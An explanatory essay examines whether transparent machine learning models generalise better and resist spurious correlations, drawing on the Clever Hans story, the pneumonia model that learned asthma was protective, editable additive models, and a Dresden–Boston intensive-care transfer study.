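# Does Transparency Help Models Generalise and Resist Spurious Correlations?

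## The claim, and the ways it could be true

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer program fits to examples. Given the records of thousands of past patients, each labelled with, for instance, whether the patient died, the program adjusts the function until its outputs match the labels. A model is transparent if a person can read it and see which inputs it uses and how it combines them. A short list of if-then rules is transparent, and so is a points score that a doctor could add up on a card. A deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees is opaque, because nobody can follow its computation by reading it. Researchers have developed separate methods for explaining the behaviour of opaque models after training, and the accounts these methods produce are called post hoc explanations.

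Models often do worse on data from outside the place that supplied their training data. One common reason is that a pattern that predicted the label in the training data does not predict it elsewhere. Many researchers hold that transparency protects against this. They argue that if people can inspect the features a model uses, the model is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on new hospitals, populations or datasets. The idea has spread well beyond medicine. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a paper on software that predicts which mutations drive cancer, states that performance "cannot be trusted without transparency in the prediction process".

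Researchers often call the failure a Clever Hans effect, after a horse. In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose book *Clever Hans* appeared in English in 1911, then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face, which relaxed at the correct tap. Von Osten did not know he was giving these cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning models, and a later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists cases in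 computer vision, medical imaging, language models and networked sensors.

More exhibitions would never have exposed Hans, since the cue was present at all of them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about models with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. This differs from overfitting, where a model fails even on new examples from the same source as its training data. Rules based on location, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) or shape,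 as intended, all work on such examples. An internal test, on held-out data from the same source, therefore cannot distinguish the three rules, and an external test, on data from another source, is needed.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not hold where people will use the model. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation instead of the features the task is about. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation, but some models trained on it may not learn the shortcut.

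### Rudin's case for transparent models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), makes the best-known case for transparency. Rudin mainly objects to building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She wants developers to use interpretable models instead, by which she usually means models "constrained in model form" so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain.

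Much of her argument is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. Her leading example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. She argues that such simple models should exist because finite data usually permit many models with close to the best available accuracy, a group she calls the Rashomon set. If the group is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

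Two of her examples concern generalisation. She reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding false assumptions and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains. She also cites an X-ray classifier that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not the disease. With an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", she writes, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". A classifier that relies on the equipment label can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment.

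The grid project is good evidence that reading a model can improve it, but Rudin does not report how the improved models did in another city. The Rashomon argument is also about accuracy on one dataset. Models in the set score about the same on that dataset but disagree on individual cases, so they may perform very differently on other data, and it does not follow that the readable one will do best there. Rudin's remark about the X-ray classifier is a prediction about what people would notice, which an experiment can check.

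### Restriction, inspection and correction

Transparency could improve generalisation by three routes, and they need different evidence.

Restriction works on the model before anyone looks at it. A model with a few meaningful inputs has less room for a shortcut than one with access to every pixel. Rudin's rule lists show the mechanism, since the algorithm behind them minimises

error on the training data + λ × number of rules.

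With λ at 0.01, a rule is kept only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. This excludes many weak accidental patterns, but not strong ones. A model can also be restricted without being readable. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, are quite opaque, yet Geirhos and colleagues note that one could not have taken the location shortcut in their toy task.

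Inspection relies on people. Someone looks at the model or at an explanation of it, recognises a feature that has no business being there, and removes it or rejects the model. Readers of a pneumonia risk model, for instance, found that it had learned asthma was protective. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried to make inspection possible for any classifier with a method called LIME. To explain one prediction about a document, LIME makes many variants of the document by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model g to the classifier's outputs f, choosing the weights that minimise

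Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where π(z) is larger for variants z that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also reported that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. The newsgroup case is close to ideal for inspection, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A radiologist may find it harder to tell whether a bright patch in the corner of a lung is relevant to a diagnosis.

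Correction changes training so that a model scores worse when it relies on the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues explain that ordinary training allows shortcuts because the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Developers can change the loss, add a penalty that uses extra information about the training examples, or alter the data so that the shortcut no longer works. Someone must first identify the wrong feature, and inspection is one way to do that. Deleting the feature may not be enough. Removing applicants' names did not stop Amazon's hiring tool from favouring men, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

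More recently, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar claim with a condition attached. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that interpretability could help people fix known failures, detect faulty mechanisms behind correct outputs, and predict failures before they happen, but only if its findings are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say many current findings do not meet this standard.

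### Spurious depends on where the model will be used

In statistics, a spurious correlation is non-causal, meaning that two things vary together by chance or because a third thing drives both. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to unseen data. Papers also objected that it was irrelevant to the task (104), socially harmful (80) or unlike what a human would use (53), and some made several of these complaints.

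A correlation can be spurious by the causal definition but not by the practical one. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both, so a model could predict tides fairly well from night-time brightness, even though brightness does not cause them. The predictions would stay fairly good because the relation is stable. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the running example of a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, so the background is informative. It is relevant if the aim is to classify birds by habitat, but spurious if the aim is to recognise them by their bodies.

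No model can generalise to every possible dataset, since any correlation fails in some of them. So nobody can call a correlation spurious without some idea of where the model will be used. Bell and Wang observe that authors rarely say which populations or settings they have in mind.

The restriction route assumes that meaningful features are also stable, which recent evidence complicates. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a strong version of that assumption on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained some models only on features that causally influence the outcome and others on all available features, then tested both in the original and new domains. The models with all the features were more accurate in both settings on every task, and their accuracy fell no further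 in the new domains than that of the causal models. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), objects that many of the non-causal features were stable across these domains, while several of the supposedly causal ones were not. This is a fair criticism of the result as a test of causal theory, but it hardly weakens the practical lesson that a meaningful feature can still shift. However, Nastl and Hardt compared sets of features, not transparent and opaque models.

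### Changes in inputs and changes in what they mean

Data can differ between two places in two ways. The inputs X can change while their relation to the label Y stays the same, which is a change in P(X). For example, a second hospital may have older patients, but a 75-year-old with a given set of test results faces the same risk at both. The relation itself can also change, so that the same test results go with a different risk at the second hospital. This is a change in P(Y|X).

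*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in inputs dominate in image recognition, where people label the same picture the same way everywhere. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are common in tabular data, because important variables are missing and hidden causes differ from place to place. Medical images don't fit neatly into either category, since a scan can carry traces of the machine and the ward as well as the body.

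The distinction matters because a spurious correlation fails when the relation between a feature and the outcome changes. A model that predicts well on unfamiliar inputs can extend its curves sensibly into regions with little data, but it may still depend on a hospital marker.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a disease, and a model receives two yes-or-no inputs for each patient. One is a clinical sign that agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of patients. The other is a marker on the scan that agrees in 95%, perhaps because the sickest patients go to one particular machine. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two inputs are independent.

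Under these conditions the best possible model is a simple sum, and logistic regression will find it given enough data. Each cue adds to the log-odds of disease if it points to disease, and subtracts the same amount if it points away. The amount is the logarithm of how often the cue is right divided by how often it is wrong:

- sign: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39
- marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

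When the two cues disagree, the model's prediction follows the marker. A patient with the sign but without the marker scores 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, a 17% probability of disease, so the model predicts "healthy". The sign never changes a prediction, so the model is right exactly as often as the marker is.

Now take the model to other hospitals, where the sign is as reliable as before but the marker is not.

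| Model | Home (marker agrees 95%) | Hospital where it agrees 90% | Hospital where it agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Sign only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the last hospital, a patient with the sign but no marker has a 97% chance of disease, but the model still gives 17%. Dropping the marker lowers accuracy by 15 points at the first hospital and raises it by 70 at the last. It also lowers accuracy at the middle hospital. Dropping the marker helps only where it agrees with the disease less than 80% of the time, so whether it is "spurious" depends on where the model is used. If the model serves a mixture of patients from the first and last hospitals, dropping the marker improves overall accuracy once more than about 18% of them come from the last.

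A reader can tell from the two weights that the model uses the marker, that the sign cannot outweigh it, and that accuracy anywhere will equal the marker's agreement rate there. The reader cannot tell what that rate will be at another hospital, because an excellent blood test that agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time would get the same weight of 2.94. To distinguish the marker from such a test, the reader has to know from outside the model what the marker is and why it tracks the disease at this hospital. The reader may miss the problem if the column has an unhelpful name, or remove only half of it if the brightness of the scan carries the same information as the marker.

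The transparent form doesn't make the model safer by itself either. An opaque network that learned the best rule from the same two inputs would also score 95% where it was trained and 10% at the last hospital. Restricting the model can even make things worse. Rudin's penalty on the number of rules would delete the sign, because it corrects no errors, and leave a one-line model consisting only of the shortcut.

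### Kinds of transparency

An additive model predicts with a sum of curves, one for each input, so a reader can plot the effect of age or blood pressure on its own. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared one of these with LightGBM, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, on 22 datasets. For each dataset, they removed a connected region of the data, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22. Its average advantage was 0.25 on the R² scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction, but two datasets accounted for over 60% of the total advantage. This result directly supports the restriction route, but it has a large limitation. The experiment changed only the inputs, and Dimitriadis and colleagues deliberately left out changes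 in correlations, which are the kind that expose a shortcut.

A saliency map is a post hoc explanation that marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, usually as a heatmap over an image. Rudin objects that it shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. A map may still be enough to reveal a shortcut when the network relies on a plainly irrelevant part of the image, such as a hospital marker at the edge of an X-ray.

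A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the narrowing of a joint, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. An expert can check the concepts and overrule a wrong one. Lee and colleagues point out that the method depends on experts to list the concepts, and that these lists do not carry over easily from one task to another.

Large language models have no short list of inputs to read, so researchers look for features inside the network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as many rarely active features, which people then try to name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses hope that these features could become a "test set for safety" for models that behave well in training. It reports that features learned from text alone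 also responded to images, and treats this as grounds for optimism, but warns readers not to infer too much.

Names for internal features can also be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other males. A neuron that activates for these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data cannot settle which. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", but may not be if it represents "male". Like the network in the star and moon experiment, the person naming the feature has two rules that fit everything seen so far. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether internal structure can still predict behaviour, using 270 small models that classified strings of brackets. Models with a certain kind of internal component usually followed a rule about nesting on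 unfamiliar strings. Some of these components suppressed the rule, however, so the structure was a useful predictor of the behaviour but not always its cause.

### Three questions for each case

Evidence for one route is easily mistaken for evidence for another, so each case needs three separate questions.

1. Does the transparent model transfer better? This calls for a transparent and an opaque model trained on the same data, with an external test of both. A small drop in accuracy is not enough if the transparent model started lower and also finished lower.
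2. Do people see the shortcut? This calls for people who look at a model or its explanations without knowing the answer in advance, and for a model whose shortcut the experimenters have confirmed by other means.
3. Does acting on it help? This calls for an external test before and after someone removes the feature or retrains the model, because a cleaner explanation can come with no gain in accuracy anywhere else.

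## A pneumonia risk model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh tried to predict pneumonia patients' chances of dying, using what doctors knew when the patients arrived. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Over the range that mattered for deciding whom to admit, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

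One method produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5, predict low risk. Twenty years later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reported that the system had also learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The paper explains that doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. If a model used this pattern to send asthmatics home, they would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

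The project also had more accurate neural networks. On one of its two datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix that, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

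The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as a feature but do not include the rule, so the story comes from a later account by Caruana, who had worked on the project. In it, he does not estimate how much of the asthmatics' advantage came from intensive care.

### A shortcut that another hospital might not expose

The asthma pattern could hold at every hospital where doctors treat asthmatics this way, but it would fail once hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit. Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption is wrong for asthmatics, but the internal test could not show this because every patient in it had been treated in hospital. An external test on another hospital's inpatients might have missed it too.

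The project's second dataset did include outpatients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used data from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax to train and test 11 new models, and a neural network did best. But doctors had chosen which patients to send home, so the data cannot directly show what would have happened to the admitted asthmatics if they had been sent home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would show this, but the 1997 paper rejects such a trial as unethical.

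### A model made of curves

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g turns this probability into log-odds. β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. The algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 terms in all. A clinician can view each pair as a heat map.

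To read a curve, the clinician finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off a score. Scores above zero raise the risk and scores below zero reduce it. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, so if every other term is zero, the total is −1.85 and the risk is about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least another point, which raises the risk to 30% or more.

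The model was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues report these results on the 4,352 test patients:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable model was clearly no less accurate here. It also nearly matched boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784) on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training patients for that task came from 2011 and 2012 and the test patients from 2013, so the models were tested on a later year but not on a different population.

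### What people found by reading it

The asthma curve showed the same pattern as the old rule. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that, as with asthma, these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either problem, even though it had readable models. Some of those models were long, however, and the rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules.

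The researchers found a different problem in the heart rate curve, which was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When they checked the data, they found no patients recorded in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. If another hospital entered a normal heart rate as 72, the model would have to use a part of the curve with no data behind it. Someone without medical knowledge could see why that might cause errors, but they would have to inspect the curve first.

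This is good evidence for inspection, because people read a model, recognised a dangerous pattern and found others they had not been looking for. It is not a controlled test, though, because the researchers already knew about the asthma pattern when they inspected the 2015 model. It also doesn't show that the edited model works better elsewhere. Caruana and colleagues explain how to make the edit but report no accuracy for the edited model, either on the original data or on another population.

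### What happens when someone deletes the term

A clinician can set the asthma curve to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

Deleting the term can still make the model less accurate on the original data, because asthmatics in those hospitals did die less often. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic inpatients die and 11% of the others do, that one patient in ten has asthma, and that the patients are otherwise alike. The original model predicts 5% for the asthmatics. With the term deleted, it predicts about 10% for everyone, which fits the hospital records less well. Suppose also that 25% of the asthmatics would die if they were sent home. The edited model is closer to this risk, which is the one that matters when deciding whom to admit, but it still understates it by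 more than half. To correct this, someone would have to set the asthma score to about one point above zero, and they couldn't estimate that number from the inpatient data.

Correlated features also make the asthma effect hard to remove. The 46 features include ten yes-or-no conditions, one of which is asthma, and a count of how many of the ten each patient has. If a developer drops the asthma column and retrains the model, subtracting the other nine conditions from the count still gives 1 for asthmatics and 0 for everyone else. An additive model can do this subtraction by fitting a straight line to each of these features, so it could make exactly the same predictions as before without an asthma curve to reveal the effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero without retraining avoids this, but it leaves in place any part of the effect that the model had already assigned to wheezing, chronic lung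 disease or the count.

### Tools for editing

Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 on test data is not safe to use on patients unless an expert can understand and edit it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, an editing tool that displays each curve and lets users flatten, smooth or delete parts of it while watching the effect on accuracy.

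A group that included a physician used the tool on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative edit because asthmatics may really be at higher risk. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This lowered accuracy by only 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 training patients, but it affected just 28 of those patients, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the edit.

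A physician also edited a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs brought the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. These edits reflect both medical knowledge and a judgement about which mistakes are worse, so a hospital with different priorities might reasonably edit the model differently.

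Users also disagreed about what needed fixing. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan repayment model that gave low scores to applicants with very little debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such applicants may have little experience with loans, but two of the five removed it anyway. Another participant recalled that smoothing small bumps and forcing curves to only rise or only fall had improved accuracy in deployment. Correcting a model is meant to bring this kind of benefit, but this is one person's recollection. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, and they say an edited model has to be judged in its intended use.

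*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) tested larger edits on a model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The additive model had learned that very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. The researchers redrew the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to a river, and corrected the related pairwise terms. On held-out sites from the same earthquake, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits fixed 56 wrong predictions and introduced 109 new ones.

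The researchers suspect that the odd patterns stood in for soil type, which was not among the model's inputs. If so, the original model was relying on a local coincidence, and the edited one might do better after an earthquake on different soil. But a good edit would probably lower accuracy on the original data, as a bad one would, so only a test on another earthquake could tell them apart.

### Different curves from the same data

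Rudin's argument that many models fit a dataset about equally well is also a problem for anyone interpreting additive models. Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to the same data in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). On the Florida reoffending data, one model showed almost no effect of race, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong one. Across ten datasets, including the pneumonia data, the four best methods had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so an internal test gives little reason to prefer one method's curves over another's.

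Much of the disagreement comes from correlated features. Some algorithms put a shared effect on the strongest feature and leave the curves for the other features nearly flat, while other algorithms spread the effect across the features. An algorithm of the first kind could put the asthma effect on another feature, and a reader who saw a flat asthma curve would wrongly conclude that the model didn't have the asthma problem.

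Chang and colleagues prefer tree-based additive models, especially those that take each feature in turn and so give weaker features a share of the effect. These models can also show sudden changes in risk. In intensive care data, their risk curves for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, while smoother models missed the dips. Chang and colleagues think the dips occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively once they pass these thresholds, which would be a smaller version of the asthma problem. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* also uses tree-based additive models because they can show such sudden changes.

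This answer is only partly convincing. Chang and colleagues also created artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, and the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so at least some of the apparent treatment effects could come from the method. They also scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it recovered known curves in its worst case. The tree-based method closest to the 2015 model averaged 38, barely ahead of a smooth method at 35.

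A better defence is that each curve still shows exactly how its own model uses a feature. If the asthma curve is below zero, that term lowers the model's predicted risk for asthmatics. A suspicious curve is therefore worth acting on even if other models' curves look different. A flat curve is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may be using the same signal through another feature.

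## Intensive-care and COVID-19 risk models moved to other hospitals

Caruana and colleagues tested their pneumonia model on patients from the same group of hospitals that supplied its training data, so their results cannot show whether a readable model works better at other hospitals. To find out, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues trained readable and opaque models on intensive-care patients at one hospital, then tested them on patients at a hospital in another country (*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, 2026).

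### Six models and two hospitals

The university hospital in Dresden, Germany, supplied records of 25,062 patients. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 94,458 records through MIMIC-IV, a public research database. The models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, whether the stay would last at least seven days, and whether the patient would return within 72 hours of leaving.

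Every model received the same 28 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. Bohlen and colleagues left out drugs, treatments and reasons for admission because these vary more between hospitals. This removed some of the shortcuts the models were most likely to learn.

The simplest of the six models were logistic regression and a single decision tree. Two additive models were more complex, and one of them, the explainable boosting machine, belongs to the same family as the pneumonia model. The opaque models were boosted trees and a neural network. The researchers set aside a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing. They trained five versions of each model on slightly different subsets of the remaining patients and tested each version on five subsets of the test patients, which gave 25 evaluations per model and scenario.

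They measured the cost of moving a model f from a source hospital s to a target hospital t in two ways. One compares the model with its own performance at home:

Δspec(f) = AUROCₜ(f) − AUROCₛ(f)

The other compares it with the rest of the models that made the same move:

Δcomp(f) = AUROCₜ(f) − maxᵢ AUROCₜ(fᵢ)

The last term is the highest AUROC that any of the six moved models reached at the target hospital, so the best one scores zero. This measure is needed because a weak model has less to lose. Suppose one model falls from 70 to 66 and another from 80 to 72. The second loses twice as much, but a hospital would still prefer it. (Bohlen and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so guessing scores 50.)

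### Every model lost accuracy, and the opaque ones lost most

When tested at the hospital where they were trained, the opaque models had almost no advantage over the transparent ones. For predicting death, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 89.73 in Dresden and 88.53 in Boston, while the explainable boosting machine reached 89.27 and 87.62. All six models did worse when moved to another hospital. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in AUROC points.

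| Outcome | Move | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden to Boston | 6.45 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston to Dresden | 6.14 (logistic regression) | 10.15 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Dresden to Boston | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.93 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Boston to Dresden | 15.03 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (boosted trees) |
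| Readmission | Dresden to Boston | 1.15 (decision tree) | 9.56 (neural network) |
| Readmission | Boston to Dresden | 4.26 (logistic regression) | 9.17 (boosted trees) |

After the move, a simpler model also beat every opaque model in all six comparisons, so the simpler models' smaller losses were not just a result of starting lower. The explainable boosting machine was best at predicting death in both directions of transfer, and logistic regression was best at predicting long stays in both. For readmission, each was best in one direction.

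The pattern was less clear for readmission. Bohlen and colleagues ranked the six models by how much accuracy they lost, with 1 for the smallest loss. The explainable boosting machine had an average rank of 4.0, close to the neural network's 4.6. But the explainable boosting machine still predicted readmission much better than the neural network at the new hospital.

Models that predict length of stay transferred well only from Dresden to Boston. Logistic regression lost 0.8 points in that direction but 15 in the other. Long stays were harder to predict in Dresden, where the best local model scored 73.72, against 78.39 in Boston. Δspec includes such differences between hospitals, but this one accounts for only about 5 of the 15 points. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that length of stay depends on hospital policy and clinical judgement as well as on the patient's condition. Their figures imply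 that the best model transferred from Boston, a readable one, still performed poorly in Dresden, scoring no more than about 63.

### Simplicity and readability changed together

These results support the restriction route, but they do not show that readability itself helped. Nobody edited the models before moving them, so hiding the explainable boosting machine's curves would not have changed its AUROC at the new hospital.

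The readable models in this experiment were also the simple ones. The comparison between the explainable boosting machine and boosted trees comes closest to separating readability from simplicity. Both combine many small decision trees, but the explainable boosting machine keeps the effects of different inputs separate, so it cannot learn complicated interactions between them. That restriction probably helped it. Testing whether readability adds anything would require an opaque model restricted just as tightly. Bohlen and colleagues instead chose each model's settings by its accuracy at the home hospital. Most developers would do the same, but it lets flexible models fit patterns peculiar to that hospital.

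The simpler models held up significantly better in the statistical tests, but all 25 evaluations for each scenario reuse the same two hospitals. The tests are therefore good evidence about Dresden and Boston but provide little evidence about a third hospital. AUROC also depends only on ranking, so a model that doubled every patient's predicted risk could keep the same AUROC while sending many people to the wrong ward.

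Xu, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in another pair of hospital systems. In *Machine learning-based derivation and external validation of a tool to predict death*, they trained models on 475 COVID-19 patients in Seattle and tested them on patients at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. An elastic net, which is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, reached an AUROC of 0.85 in Wuhan, against 0.77 for boosted trees. The boosted trees had scored a perfect 1.0 on their own training patients, a clear sign of overfitting. They had also scored lower than the elastic net on held-out Seattle patients (0.67 against 0.72), so an internal test would have led to the same choice of model.

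Both models did better in Wuhan than in Seattle, probably because the patients who died in Wuhan were easier to tell apart from the survivors. The median ages of those who died and those who survived were 69 and 51 in Wuhan, but 66 and 55 in Seattle. A change in AUROC at a new hospital therefore reflects its patients as well as the model.

### When local data beats a borrowed model

A hospital with its own records may not need an outside model. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict death using between 250 and 16,000 patients from Dresden, with and without another 55,832 from Boston. Adding the Boston patients helped when there were few Dresden patients, but made the models worse once there were more than about 500 for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for boosted trees.

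The first of these numbers is surprisingly low. About 5.7% of the Dresden patients died, so 500 patients include fewer than 30 deaths. But the Boston patients outnumbered those 500 by more than 100 to 1, and giving the local patients more weight might have kept the Boston data useful as more local patients were added.

A small hospital can train a logistic regression on its own patients and avoid most of the problems of moving a model from another hospital. It would need several times as many patients to train boosted trees without outside data. This is a stronger practical argument for simple models than the transfer results are.

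### Inspired oxygen and albumin

To find the causes of the losses, Bohlen and colleagues then plotted how each input affected the predicted risk of death. For logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, they could plot the model itself. For boosted trees they used SHAP, a post hoc method that attributes part of each prediction to each input. They made separate plots for the models trained in Dresden and in Boston.

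Some of the curves matched well. In both hospitals, the explainable boosting machine predicted the lowest risk at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute and at a blood carbon dioxide pressure of around 40 mmHg. These values agree with established medical knowledge.

In the curves for inspired oxygen, the percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, the risk of death rose with more oxygen in Dresden and fell in Boston. One would expect a rise if sicker patients receive more oxygen. The likely cause of the difference is record-keeping. Dresden recorded patients breathing room air as receiving 21% oxygen, so its low values included many patients who needed no extra oxygen. The average was 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston, where 46% of patients had no recorded value.

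This explains why low values would be less reassuring in Boston, but it doesn't fully explain why the relation reversed. Bohlen and colleagues may have contributed to the reversal by filling gaps in the data with values from similar patients. A fairly healthy Boston patient on room air could have received a high value from someone on a ventilator.

The Boston models learned that high levels of albumin, a protein in the blood, lower the risk of death, which agrees with the medical literature. The Dresden models learned the opposite, even though albumin values had similar distributions in the two hospitals. Comparing averages would therefore not have revealed the disagreement. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that another factor affected both albumin and survival in the Dresden patients, but they do not identify it.

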